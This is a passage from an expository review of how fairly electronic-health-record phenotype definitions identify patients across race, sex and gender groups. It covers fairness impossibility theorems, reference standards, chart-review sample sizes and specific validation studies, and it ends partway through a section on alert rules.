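No definition can meet all three standards when the true prevalence differs between groups, unless it finds nobody at all. There are two ways to calculate the share of a group that a definition selects correctly. One starts from everyone selected and the other from everyone who is ill, and they must give the same answer:

recorded prevalence × positive predictive value = true prevalence × sensitivity

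If a definition has the same sensitivity and predictive value in both groups, and the condition is twice as common in group B, the definition must select twice as large a share of group B. It then fails demographic parity, as it should, because people in group B are twice as likely to need care.

A better-known version of the conflict concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both claims could be true.

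In the terms of a phenotype definition, let p be the true prevalence in a group of N people. The definition correctly selects sensitivity × p × N of them. For each correct selection it makes (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. All the wrong selections come from the (1 − p) × N people without the condition, so the share of those people whom it wrongly selects is:

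1 − specificity = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same predictive value and sensitivity but a different p, the right-hand side differs between them, so their specificities must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given equal predictive values, at least one error rate had to differ between the two groups.

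Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability rather than a yes or no. They require scores to be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the patients in each group with a score of 70% are ill. They also require the average score to be the same in both groups for ill patients (call it y) and for healthy patients (call it x).

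If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of ill people. Ten patients with a score of 70% contribute seven to the total, and on average seven of them are ill. The average score in a group therefore equals its true prevalence, p. But the average score is also a weighted average of the scores of ill and healthy people, so:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Solving for x gives:

x = (1 − y) × p ÷ (1 − p)

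Suppose ill patients have an average score of 70% in both groups. Healthy patients must then average 3.3% in a group where 10% of people are ill and 7.5% in a group where 20% are, which breaks the requirement that x be the same. The only values that work for two different prevalences are x = 0 and y = 1, so every healthy patient must have a score of zero and every ill patient a score of 100%. All the requirements can therefore hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the model is never wrong. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores assigned by a panel of doctors.

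*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that when prevalence differs between groups, no two of demographic parity, calibration and equal error rates can hold at once.

These results do not show that one standard is better than another, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the choice should depend on the use, with calibration mattering most for a score that a physician reads against a single threshold.

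The results also do not make the gap in the two-group example unavoidable. The true prevalence was 10% in both groups, so it was mathematically possible for the definition to find 80% of the ill people in each. Even when prevalence differs, a definition can have equal sensitivity and equal predictive value if its specificity is allowed to vary. For uncommon conditions, the variation can be small. With a sensitivity of 80% and a predictive value of 90% in both groups, the specificity would have to be 99.0% where 10% of people are ill and 97.8% where 20% are, a difference many hospitals would accept.

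*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) makes a similar point about prediction models in general. If a small margin of error between groups is allowed, many models can achieve nearly equal false-negative rates, false-positive rates and predictive values at once, even when prevalence differs moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it restricts models mainly when the permitted margins are very small. How much the conflict matters in practice depends on the margin a hospital will accept.

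All of this assumes that the true outcome is known. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS data record only the reoffenders who were caught. In the statistics the paper cites, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the chance of being caught differs between groups, a fairness test based on those records can give the wrong answer, and so can a test based on diagnosis codes if the chance of being diagnosed differs.

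### Finding out who is really ill

To measure a definition's sensitivity, researchers must find the ill patients it missed. Chart review is the usual method, but Gao and Gronsbell cite a figure of up to ten minutes to label one hospital discharge summary, often with several experienced clinicians working to reach agreement.

A silver standard costs far less. Sun and colleagues used a majority vote. For Crohn's disease, they counted a patient as a true case if at least three of five published definitions selected that patient. This method covers every patient in a database and needs no clinicians, but the definitions all draw on the same records, so they can all miss the same people.

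The diabetes test in the same paper has this problem. It counted patients as true cases if they met at least two of three definitions, all of which required a prescription for a diabetes drug. This excluded patients who controlled the disease through diet or whose doctors never prescribed a drug. If doctors prescribe these drugs less often to Black patients with diabetes than to white patients with diabetes, the rule excludes a larger share of the Black patients before the test begins.

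A shared gap like this can even reverse the result. In the two-group example, suppose a silver standard identifies 900 of the 1,000 true cases in group A but only 650 in group B, where more people never received a diagnosis. Suppose it also identifies every case that the definition correctly selected.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases in the silver standard | 900 | 650 |
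| Cases that the definition finds | 800 | 600 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Sensitivity against the silver standard | 89% | 92% |

The definition now appears to work slightly better for the group in which it misses twice as many people. A majority vote also penalises a new definition that uses blood tests to find people whom the older definitions overlook, because it labels those people healthy and so counts the new definition's correct selections as errors.

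Silver standards remain useful for comparing definitions on well-documented cases. If a definition misses many more of these cases in one group than in others, its developers have found a problem to fix. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence that the definition is unbiased, because the standard may leave out the patients most likely to reveal one.

Chart review is better because a clinician who reads the notes can recognise diabetes in a patient with no code or prescription, but it still misses disease that nobody tested for or wrote down.

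### How many charts a test needs

The number of true cases needed to estimate a sensitivity comes from a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

To estimate a sensitivity of about 70% to within five points at 95% confidence, n must be 323 people with the condition, and nobody knows in advance who they are. If 5% of patients have it, reviewers would have to read about 6,460 randomly chosen charts for each group to find that many cases. At ten minutes a chart, the two groups together would take more than 2,100 hours, or about a year of one person's full-time work. Even then, the margin on the difference between the groups would be about seven points, so a real gap of five points could go undetected.

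Detecting a large gap in sensitivity takes fewer cases. With around 80 true cases in each group, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% sensitivity. At a prevalence of 10%, finding that many cases would mean reviewing about 800 randomly chosen charts per group.

To save effort, researchers often review the charts of every patient the definition selects but only a sample of the rest. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*. They had reviewed the charts of all 3,336 patients in a group treated for breast cancer at Duke, so they could draw samples repeatedly and compare each estimate with the true value. The definition they tested uses records of events such as chemotherapy, imaging and hospice care to detect whether the cancer has returned.

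Of 2,503 patients with enough follow-up, 108 had a recurrence within three years. The definition found 68 of them (63%) and missed 40. Those 40 were among nearly 2,400 patients whom the definition had not selected, so a random sample of 125 of these patients would contain about two missed cases. Each missed case in the sample then represents 19 among all the unselected patients. The estimated sensitivity would be about 78% if the sample contained one missed case and 54% if it contained three. Across 500 repeated samples, 95% of the estimates fell between about 45% and 87%.

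Teams that forget to scale up the sample get a much less accurate estimate of sensitivity. Someone who counted only the reviewed charts at Duke would typically find that the definition caught 68 cases and missed two, and would report a sensitivity of 97%. In simulations by Tang and colleagues covering a range of conditions, this mistake inflated sensitivity estimates by an average of 13 percentage points.

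These figures are for all patients together. Black patients made up 23.8% of the Duke group, so a sample of 125 would include about 30 Black patients and probably one missed case or none, which is too few to estimate sensitivity usefully for this group. Drawing a fixed number of charts from each group, instead of sampling in proportion to its size, would help.

Gao and Gronsbell offer a way to estimate a definition's sensitivity more precisely without reviewing more charts. Within each group, they use the reviewed patients to learn how likely a patient is to have the condition, given the definition's score and details such as age, sex and insurance. They then estimate that probability for the unreviewed patients and calculate the sensitivity across all of them. They tested the method on a depression definition, using intensive care records from a Boston hospital for 872 reviewed patients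 and 28,766 others. It needed 43.5% fewer reviewed charts than the usual calculation to reach the same precision.

The study found no statistically significant difference between white and non-white patients, but only about a quarter of the patients were non-white, so it could have missed a moderate gap. The method also cannot correct a chart review that is itself biased. Such shortcuts can be risky if their assumptions fail. In one simulation, an older method underestimated the gap between groups while giving narrow margins of error. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time, and less than 40% of the time when more reviewed patients were added.

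### Knowing which group a patient belongs to

A test of bias also depends on how complete the demographic fields in the record are. At Duke, race was "other or unknown" for 9.0% of the breast cancer patients, and ethnicity was unknown for 5.0%. These fields were fairly complete compared with those in the studies of record filters and long COVID codes, where some health systems had no recorded race for at least half of their patients. In the three diabetes groups that Sun and colleagues compared, only 43% to 46% of patients were Black or white. The paper does not report how many of the others belonged to another racial group and how many had no recorded race.

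Missing race data can hide bias as well as shrink the sample. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 ill people in group B have no recorded race and little other information in their records, so the definition finds only 40 of them. A researcher who drops patients of unknown race will calculate group B's sensitivity from the other 800 people, of whom the definition finds 560. The result is 70% instead of 60%, which halves the measured gap with group A. This is a realistic worry because Acitores Cortina and colleagues found that filters for complete records removed patients of unknown race at the highest rate.

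Wrong entries usually shrink the measured gap as well. Suppose the true sensitivities are 80% and 60%. If clerks record 10% of the ill people in each group as members of the other, the measured sensitivities become 78% and 62%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 16. If they record 20% wrongly, it falls to 12. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the quality of the rest of the record. If staff tend to guess the race of patients whom they see only briefly, the errors could shrink or widen the gap.

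### Definitions that infer gender

Gender identity is missing far more often than race. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million adult patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The records included legal sex for all of them, but gender identity or sex assigned at birth for only 20%. In Ontario, 0.8% of nearly 400,000 primary care patients had a documented gender identity.

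Some researchers have responded by writing phenotype definitions for gender itself, mostly to identify transgender and gender-diverse patients. These definitions search for diagnosis codes such as gender dysphoria, hormone prescriptions, surgical procedures, keywords in notes, or mismatched sex and gender fields. Their sensitivity varies widely with the rules used. *Validating a Case Definition for Transgender Adults Using Administrative Data* compared nine definitions for transgender women and found sensitivities from 0.7% to 85.2%.

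Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that proposed such algorithms. Eleven reported only positive predictive value, two did no validation, and seven did a more complete validation. Most of the reported results look excellent, but they depend heavily on the reference standard and on which records the researchers checked.

| Health system | Reference standard | Records checked | Sensitivity |
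|---|---|---|---|
| University of Florida Health | Chart review | 100 charts | 100% |
| Kaiser Permanente Southern California | Chart review | 300 records containing relevant keywords | 97% |
| Mass General Brigham | Chart review | 200 records of "potentially transgender" patients | 97% |
| Fenway Health | Patients' own answers | 52,746 patients | 87% |
| Veterans Health Administration | Veterans' own answers | 1.5 million veterans | 34% |

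The validation samples in the Kaiser and Mass General Brigham studies included only patients whose records already contained some relevant sign. A transgender patient who had never told a doctor could not enter the sample, so missing that patient could not count as an error. Reviewing a random sample of charts doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who finds no mention of gender identity will normally conclude that the patient is not transgender. The algorithm will normally classify the patient the same way, and the agreement will count as accuracy even if both are wrong.

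Self-reports avoid this circularity, and among veterans the sensitivity was only 34%. The studies are hard to compare because they used different algorithms in different populations, and the one for veterans relied on diagnosis codes alone. Fenway Health, where the sensitivity was 87%, specialises in care for sexual and gender minorities, so its records probably contain more about gender than most. Still, a definition that identifies only a third of the people it should would be unacceptable for almost any disease. *Mental Health Utilization Among Transgender Veterans* used diagnosis codes to identify most of its transgender participants because the self-report field was incomplete, and cited an earlier validation study that had found the codes highly sensitive.

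Self-reports also contain errors. More than half of the veterans with a relevant code did not report a transgender or gender-diverse identity, possibly because they feared stigma. Some patients also had the wrong code. In 2017, a revision of the American codes changed the label of F64.1 from a gender identity disorder to "dual role transvestism", so many transgender adults now have a diagnosis in their records that does not describe them.

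Using inferred gender to test another definition would compound these problems. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its diabetes definition misses more transgender patients than others. If it identifies transgender patients by their hormone prescriptions and diagnosis codes, it will mostly find people who see doctors regularly and have full records. The diabetes definition will probably work well for them, and the hospital will learn little about transgender patients who avoid care. Accuracy can also vary within the group, as with an algorithm used in HIV clinics in the Bronx that was significantly less accurate for Hispanic patients.

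Gronsbell and colleagues also object to the practice on ethical grounds. An algorithm can label people as transgender without their consent, including people who chose not to tell their doctor, at a time when some American authorities have sought access to transgender patients' records. They argue that researchers should stop inferring gender from medical data and work on better ways of asking patients about it. Better questions would improve the fields considerably but still leave gaps, since 24% of respondents to the 2022 U.S. Trans Survey said they had not disclosed their gender to their healthcare providers.

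## What tests of phenotype definitions have found

Studies comparing phenotype definitions across demographic groups have found that different definitions disadvantage different groups. At one New York hospital, some definitions of Crohn's disease identified a larger share of Black patients than of white patients, and others did the opposite. A study of dementia found little difference between racial groups. The studies also used different methods to determine who actually had the condition, from a vote among existing definitions to patient questionnaires, and their results depend partly on the method.

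### Crohn's disease at a New York hospital

Sun and colleagues ran five published definitions of Crohn's disease on the records of NewYork-Presbyterian, a large teaching hospital in New York City. They compared women with men, and Black patients with white patients. One definition, HERA, comes from an OHDSI study of health equity. The other four are named after each paper's first author.

| Definition | What it requires besides a Crohn's code | Patients selected | Women | Black patients, as a share of Black and white patients |
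|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ananthakrishnan | Nothing | 12,933 | 53% | 12% |
| HERA | No earlier Crohn's diagnosis | 7,307 | 56% | 13% |
| Thirumurthi | Hospital stay or emergency visit, age 18 or over | 3,257 | 51% | 20% |
| Benchimol | Five diagnoses in four years, none earlier | 2,154 | 52% | 13% |
| Stepaniuk | Hospital stay or emergency visit | 1,075 | 49% | 17% |

The two definitions that required a hospital stay or emergency visit selected the highest proportions of Black patients and the lowest proportions of women (percentages calculated from the paper's counts). This comparison does not require knowing which patients really had Crohn's disease, because all five definitions used the same hospital's records.

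Sensitivity followed a similar pattern. The Thirumurthi and Stepaniuk definitions were more sensitive for men and Black patients, while the HERA and Benchimol definitions, which also count outpatient visits, tended to be more sensitive for women and white patients. Sun and colleagues think that men and Black patients at this hospital were more likely to be diagnosed or treated during a hospital stay or an emergency visit, and women and white patients in a clinic. They cite earlier research in which Black children and adolescents with Crohn's disease were more likely to return repeatedly to the emergency department.

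If 60% of Black patients and 40% of white patients with the disease had been to the emergency department or a ward for it, a definition limited to those visits could find at most those shares of each group. The higher sensitivity for Black patients would then be a by-product of worse care. A reminder based on this definition would reach a larger share of Black patients, but only after a flare-up had sent them to hospital.

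All five definitions gave a higher recorded prevalence for white patients than for Black patients. Sun and colleagues cite research that found similar true prevalence in both groups, and they suspect that unequal access to care explains the difference. This is plausible, but a teaching hospital also attracts patients from elsewhere who want a specialist. If more of those patients are white, recorded prevalence would be higher among white patients even if the hospital missed no cases. Recorded prevalence was also higher for men than for women, and the difference was significant for every definition except HERA. Four of the five definitions still selected more women than men, presumably because the hospital had more female patients overall.

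### What the majority vote left out

The majority vote required at least three of the five definitions to agree, but only two, Ananthakrishnan and HERA, accept a single outpatient diagnosis. To count as a true case, a patient therefore had to meet at least one of the other three, which require a hospital stay, an emergency visit or five diagnoses in four years. A patient whose specialist had recorded Crohn's disease four times in a clinic, but who had no hospital stay or emergency visit, could not count as a true case, however certain the diagnosis.

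The effect on the results is large. The three stricter definitions together selected at most 6,486 different people, so no more than that could count as true cases. The Ananthakrishnan definition selected 12,933 people, so at least about half of them had to count as false positives, whether or not they had the disease.

The vote could also create a racial difference where none existed. If Black patients receive more of their care in the emergency department, more of them will meet the stricter definitions and so pass the vote. A broad definition will then appear to have a higher positive predictive value for Black patients, as HERA and Ananthakrishnan did. This would not be evidence that doctors give the Crohn's code to white patients more carelessly.

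Positive predictive value also differed by sex. It was higher for men under the HERA and Benchimol definitions, which exclude people with an earlier Crohn's diagnosis, and higher for women under the Thirumurthi definition, which does not. Sun and colleagues infer that women more often had an earlier, possibly relevant diagnosis in their records. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only three definitions, which also differ in the visits they count.

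### Diabetes definitions and insulin

The same study compared three definitions of type 2 diabetes, which all require a prescription for a diabetes drug. The Miller definition counts insulin as a diabetes drug and selected 126,332 people. LEGEND, from an OHDSI study of blood pressure drugs, does not count insulin and selected 132,358. The PheKB definition also leaves out insulin, has a shorter list of other drugs, and selected only 6,155.

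The Miller definition was about equally sensitive for all groups. LEGEND was more sensitive for Black patients and women, and PheKB for white patients and men. Sun and colleagues suggest that leaving out insulin may explain the differences, and that developers who want to include everyone with type 2 diabetes should consider counting insulin. Some people with the disease take no other diabetes drug, so a definition that leaves out insulin misses them. If taking only insulin is more common in one group, the definition will be less sensitive for that group.

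But insulin cannot be the whole explanation, because LEGEND and PheKB both leave it out and their demographic differences are in opposite directions. PheKB's shorter drug list may matter more. Sun and colleagues think women and white patients were more likely to receive the drugs on that list, while men and Black patients were more likely to receive insulin or something else. This would fit the racial difference in PheKB's sensitivity, but not the difference by sex, since PheKB was more sensitive for men. A better test would be to add insulin to each definition, change nothing else and rerun it.

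The majority vote is a weak reference standard here too. Because PheKB identifies far fewer patients than the other two definitions, a two-out-of-three majority mostly means that Miller and LEGEND agree. If they agreed on even half of Miller's patients, the vote would count more than 63,000 people as true cases, and PheKB's overall sensitivity could not exceed 10%. A hospital that used PheKB for reminders would then miss at least nine in ten of the people whom the other two definitions agree on, which is a much bigger problem than the gap between groups.

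Recorded prevalence was higher for Black patients than for white patients under all three diabetes definitions, the opposite of the result for Crohn's disease. Sun and colleagues cite research that found roughly equal rates of diabetes in Black and white Americans after accounting for income and education. Black patients were therefore not under-represented in the diabetes groups at this hospital, although recorded prevalence cannot show how many people with diabetes each definition missed.

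### Dementia definitions learned from data

In *Characterizing subgroup performance of probabilistic phenotype algorithms within older adults*, Banda, Shah and Periyakoil (2022) tested whether definitions that a computer learns from past patients work badly for groups with few patients in the data. They studied definitions of dementia, Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and Parkinson's disease, using the records of 3.1 million patients at Stanford. Of these patients, 39% were white, 10% were Asian and 3% were Black, and race was unknown for 34%.

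Banda and colleagues' software, APHRODITE, starts with a keyword or code that strongly suggests the disease and treats everyone whose record contains it as a case. It then trains a model to tell these patients from others, using what was in each record before the keyword or code first appeared. The researchers matched cases with controls of the same race, gender and age whose records were of similar length, and did not give the models race as an input.

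They then varied the racial mix of the training data, training some models on all patients, some on equal numbers from each racial group, some on a single group, and some on every group but one. They tested each model on patients who were not in its training data and measured how much its accuracy and sensitivity varied between racial groups.

For dementia and Alzheimer's disease, racial differences in performance were small. Even when Banda and colleagues trained a model on one racial group and tested it on another, its accuracy stayed within 8% of the baseline. They concluded that racial differences in performance were neither widespread nor consistent across conditions. About 60% of the dementia patients were white and 5% were Black, yet the model worked about as well for both groups. This is evidence against the idea that a definition learned mostly from white patients must work badly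 for everyone else.

The results for mild cognitive impairment and Parkinson's disease varied more, by about 10% on average and by up to 30%. Training on equal numbers from each group did not remove the variation. Some of it may be chance, because the study had few patients from some groups. Only 1.3% of the Parkinson's patients, about 89 people, were Black, and a quarter of them went into the test set. With 22 cases and as many controls, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The test set would have had only about four Native American patients with Parkinson's disease. The dementia test set had about 210 Black cases, so its estimates were much more precise.

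The study's reference standard was a set of published rules, and the learned definitions found between 94% and more than 99% of the patients those rules selected. Both the rules and the training data depend on what clinicians recorded, so the study could not detect a racial gap in undiagnosed dementia. It shows that, for dementia and Alzheimer's disease, learning from data added little racial bias to any bias already in the records, but it does not measure how much the records contained.

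Banda and colleagues also warn that a difference in performance does not always mean harm, and that trying to remove it can make a model worse for every group. They excluded patients of unknown race, who made up 19% to 23% of those with each condition, so the results may not hold for these patients.

### Social needs, checked with a survey

Patients can report problems that no clinician recorded. For *Development and validation of computable social phenotypes for health-related social needs* (2025), Gregory, Kasthurirathne and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in primary care in Indianapolis and in Gainesville, Florida, about food, housing, money and transport. Sixty-three percent reported a problem with at least one of these. The team then tested how well definitions based on medical records identified the same people.

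They wrote one set of definitions by hand. Six team members suggested signs of each need that most hospitals record, such as a referral to a food pantry, a diagnosis code for homelessness or several changes of address. A patient with any sign of a need counted as having that need. For the other set, they trained a model for each need on 78 items from the record.

They compared the two using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the need receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

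| Need | Patients reporting it | Sensitivity, written rules | Sensitivity, trained models | AUC, written rules | AUC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial strain | 36% | 62% | 36% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Food insecurity | 41% | 12% | 54% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Housing instability | 41% | 7% | 44% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Transport barriers | 30% | 5% | 35% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Any of these | 63% | 60% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.75 |

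The written rules performed about equally poorly across racial and ethnic groups. The trained models performed better overall, but for all five measures their AUC was significantly lower for Hispanic or non-white patients than for non-Hispanic white patients. The models generally performed similarly for men and women, but they performed worse for women on financial strain.

Gregory and colleagues trace the racial gap to the items the models relied on most. These included counts of missed appointments and visits, which depend on access to care as well as need. The models also relied heavily on Medicaid coverage (public insurance for people on low incomes) and marital status, which hospitals record less reliably for some racial groups, according to earlier studies. The team had kept missed appointments and visit counts out of the written rules because they worried about this kind of bias.

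That explanation makes sense, but the gap may have another cause. Florida supplied 32% of the white patients and only 10% of the others, and the Florida patients had more primary care visits on average. If the models worked better on the Florida records for reasons unrelated to race, that would improve the results for white patients more than for the others. Comparing racial groups within each health system would help separate the two explanations.

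The equal results for the written rules also don't rule out a large difference in sensitivity between groups. For a definition that gives only a yes or no, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If the housing rule found 10% of those in need in one group and 4% in another, with the same specificity, the AUC would differ by 0.03. The study could easily miss a difference that small, even though people in need in the first group would be two and a half times as likely to get help.

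Choosing the definition with the smaller gap between groups would not necessarily help the disadvantaged group. The housing rule found 7% of the people in need, while the trained model found 44%. The model could be much less sensitive for Black patients than for white patients and still find many more Black patients in need than the rule. A clinic choosing between them should compare how many people in each group it would reach, as well as the gap between groups. Given this modest performance, Gregory and colleagues suggest using such definitions to decide which patients to ask about social needs, so the patients themselves would confirm whether they have them.

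### Long COVID, checked against symptoms

*Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID* (2026) estimates how many people with lasting symptoms never receive the little-used long COVID code. It uses data from RECOVER, a large American research programme on the condition. Participants completed symptom surveys every three months, and some also used an app to share their medical records. The study covered 1,501 adults with a known date of first infection.

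The researchers scored 11 symptoms, including fatigue, brain fog and loss of smell, and gave more points to those most closely associated with past infection. Participants who scored 11 points or more at any survey between 3 and 48 months after infection counted as having highly symptomatic long COVID. This group included 376 participants, or 25%.

Only 15% of these 376 people had the U09.9 code in their records. Adding the older placeholder code, B94.8, raised sensitivity to 34%. Positive predictive values were 64% and 67%, so about a third of the people with either code scored below the threshold. Some of them probably had milder long COVID, since 91% of the people with either code had at least one of the 11 symptoms.

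The team also trained a model on 941 groups of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results, plus age, sex and numbers of visits. On 376 people set aside for testing (coincidentally also the number of severe cases), it had an AUC of 0.80. At a cut-off set for 95% specificity, it identified 47% of people with severe symptoms, about three times the share that U09.9 identified in the whole group.

| Group in the test set | People | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
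|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 266 | 0.79 | 0.73–0.86 |
| Men | 110 | 0.80 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 273 | 0.78 | 0.70–0.84 |
| Hispanic | 48 | 0.88 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 20 | 0.94 | 0.78–1.00 |
| Non-Hispanic Asian | 15 | 0.64 | 0.15–1.00 |
| Aged 18 to 45 | 192 | 0.83 | 0.76–0.90 |
| Over 65 | 68 | 0.67 | 0.48–0.83 |
| In a medically underserved area | 67 | 0.80 | 0.69–0.91 |
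| Not in such an area | 309 | 0.79 | 0.72–0.85 |

The model performed about equally well for men and women, and for people in areas with and without good access to care. The racial comparison is too small to be useful. In the whole study, 18% of Black participants had severe symptoms, so the 20 in the test set probably included about four cases. One patient with an unusual record could change the AUC of 0.94 substantially. The clearest concern is the drop in performance for people over 65. The researchers call it small, but 0.67 is well below the 0.83 for the youngest group, even though the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

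The model also depends on how much medical attention people received. Its strongest predictors included having had an electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Even a normal result for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, was more common in people with severe symptoms (65%) than in the others (46%), presumably because doctors were looking for a cause. Someone with the same symptoms whose doctor ordered no tests would tend to get a lower score.

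Such people were probably rare in the study. Only 11% of eligible RECOVER participants shared their records, which required access to an online patient portal. Those who shared them were more likely than other participants to be white, older and university educated. The symptom surveys account for people without a diagnosis, but only those who joined the study and had records to share. The results may therefore be too optimistic for groups with less access to care.

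Among survey participants, severe symptoms were more common in women (28%) than in men (18%), which suggests that the excess of women among patients with the code is at least partly real. But 72% of the participants were women, and people with lasting symptoms may have been especially keen to take part. If this was more true of women than of men, the survey would exaggerate the difference.

### Testing overlapping groups

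Most of these studies examined race and sex separately, which can hide a problem that affects only some combinations of the two. For example, a definition might identify 60% of the Black women and white men who have a disease, but 80% of the Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, its sensitivity would be 70% for women, men, Black patients and white patients, so comparing results by race and then by sex would show no difference.

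In *A Generalized Tool to Assess Algorithmic Fairness in Disease Phenotype Definitions*, Zelko and Manjourides (2025) present software that calculates common fairness measures for a phenotype definition, both for broad groups and for combinations of many characteristics. They demonstrate it on a database in OMOP, the shared data format that OHDSI uses, which should make similar checks easier at other hospitals with data in that format.

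Finding enough patients is difficult. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If detecting a large gap in sensitivity took about 80 true cases in each combination, a hospital would need 3,200 confirmed cases, spread evenly across them. Testing so many combinations also means that some will look different by chance. The quality of the hospital's reference standard also limits how good the software can be.

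### Definitions that language models write or apply

Large language models could make phenotype definitions much less work to produce. *SHREC* (2025), a framework for using them this way, notes that developers have traditionally had to do a lot of slow manual review, such as matching each item in a definition to the right database fields. A language model can help find existing definitions, turn a written definition into a database query, or read a patient's notes and decide whether the patient meets the definition.

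In *Biomedical literature-based clinical phenotype definition discovery using large language models*, Binkheder, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a searchable collection of more than two million sentences relevant to defining conditions from health records. They first used a conventional classifier to pick out 459,406 abstracts of papers likely to contain such definitions. They then used BioBERT, a relatively small language model trained on biomedical papers, to find the relevant sentences in the full texts. Its F-measure, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one score, was 91%.

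This saves a developer a lot of reading, but the score measures whether a sentence concerns a definition, not the definition's quality. A search for type 2 diabetes could return many definitions that require a prescription. A developer who used the most common version would copy that requirement and any bias that comes with it.

A developer can turn a definition into a query by giving a language model the written criteria. The model must identify each criterion, match it to codes and database fields, and join the parts with the right ANDs, ORs and time limits. An expert checks the query before running it. Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, tested two leading models on five phenotypes with three kinds of documentation. Both models captured the overall logic from structured text but did much worse when they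 had only a diagram. The team found seven types of error and concluded that poor documentation was a bigger obstacle than the models' ability.

Small errors in logic can affect many patients. In the Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist diabetes registry, a model that mistakenly required all three kinds of evidence, instead of any two, would exclude more than 30,000 people. The loss would tend to be greatest among groups with fewer tests or prescriptions in their records. Even a perfect translation would reproduce any bias in the original definition.

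A language model's errors in reading notes can also depend on how clinicians write about different patients, and researchers have begun to measure these errors by demographic group. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026) used language models to classify symptoms in the notes of patients with implanted vagus nerve stimulators. The largest model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, had a positive predictive value of 95% for both men and women and performed consistently across racial groups. Smaller models varied more; LLaMA-3.2-3B, for example, had an F-measure of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients.

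The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because some groups were very small. A second test set included only one Asian patient and two Black patients. Equal positive predictive values also cannot show whether a model missed more symptoms in one group. More capable models may make fewer reading mistakes, but they still cannot find symptoms that the clinician didn't write down.

Privacy rules can prevent such tests. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) used non-generative language software to find common problems of old age in hospital documents. Identifying details had been removed, and the organisations responsible for the data did not allow the researchers to link the documents to patients' identities, so the researchers could not compare the software's performance by sex, ethnicity or deprivation. They considered this an important limitation because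 earlier studies had found that clinicians' use of negative or stigmatising language varied with the patient's race.

### Which differences are well established

The studies with the most patients generally had the weakest ways of deciding who was ill.

| Study | Reference standard | Groups compared | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Majority vote of definitions | Women and men, Black and white patients | Up to 12,933 patients per Crohn's definition and 132,358 per diabetes definition |
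| Banda and colleagues | Published rules | Racial groups | 6,644 to 16,998 cases per condition |
| Gregory and colleagues | Survey answers | Non-Hispanic white patients and all others, women and men | 1,550 patients |
| *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID* | Reported symptoms | Race and ethnicity, sex, age, access to care | 1,501 participants, 376 in the test set |

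The best-supported finding is that which visits a definition counts can change the demographic mix of the patients it selects. Among Black and white patients with a Crohn's code, the share who were Black ranged from 12% under the broadest definition to 20% under one that required a hospital or emergency visit. That difference is too large to be chance, and it does not depend on the majority vote. The direction could differ in a city where other groups rely more on emergency care.

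The clearest evidence of a racial gap in accuracy comes from the trained models of social needs. The gap appeared for all five measures, and the researchers checked the models against patients' own reports. But this was a single study that combined Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, so it cannot show which group the models performed worst for.

The dementia result is good evidence that, at least for dementia and Alzheimer's disease, a learned definition can agree with written rules about equally well across racial groups. The larger differences for Parkinson's disease, the effect of leaving out insulin, and the racial differences in the long COVID model are still uncertain.

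These studies do not establish that phenotype definitions generally miss a larger share of Black patients than of white patients. Most could not have detected such a pattern if missed diagnoses caused it, because their reference standards left out undiagnosed people. The long COVID study could have found such people, but only 16 of its Black participants had severe symptoms, far too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity.

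## When a definition decides who triggers an alert

An alert rule can recommend care only for patients whose records contain the data it tests. Most rules treat missing data as a "no", so a patient who was never asked about an illness gets the same result as one who doesn't have it. This is the simplest way a phenotype definition can lead to unequal care, because it requires neither a statistical model nor a mistake by a clinician.

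### How a blank becomes a "no"

Suppose a hospital reminds doctors about eye examinations for people with diabetes, using this rule:

HbA1c ≥ 6.5% AND NOT (eye examination in the past 12 months)

If a patient has never had an HbA1c test, database software usually evaluates the first condition as "unknown" rather than true or false. A query returns only the patients for whom the whole rule is true, so it leaves out the untested patient along with everyone whose result was normal.

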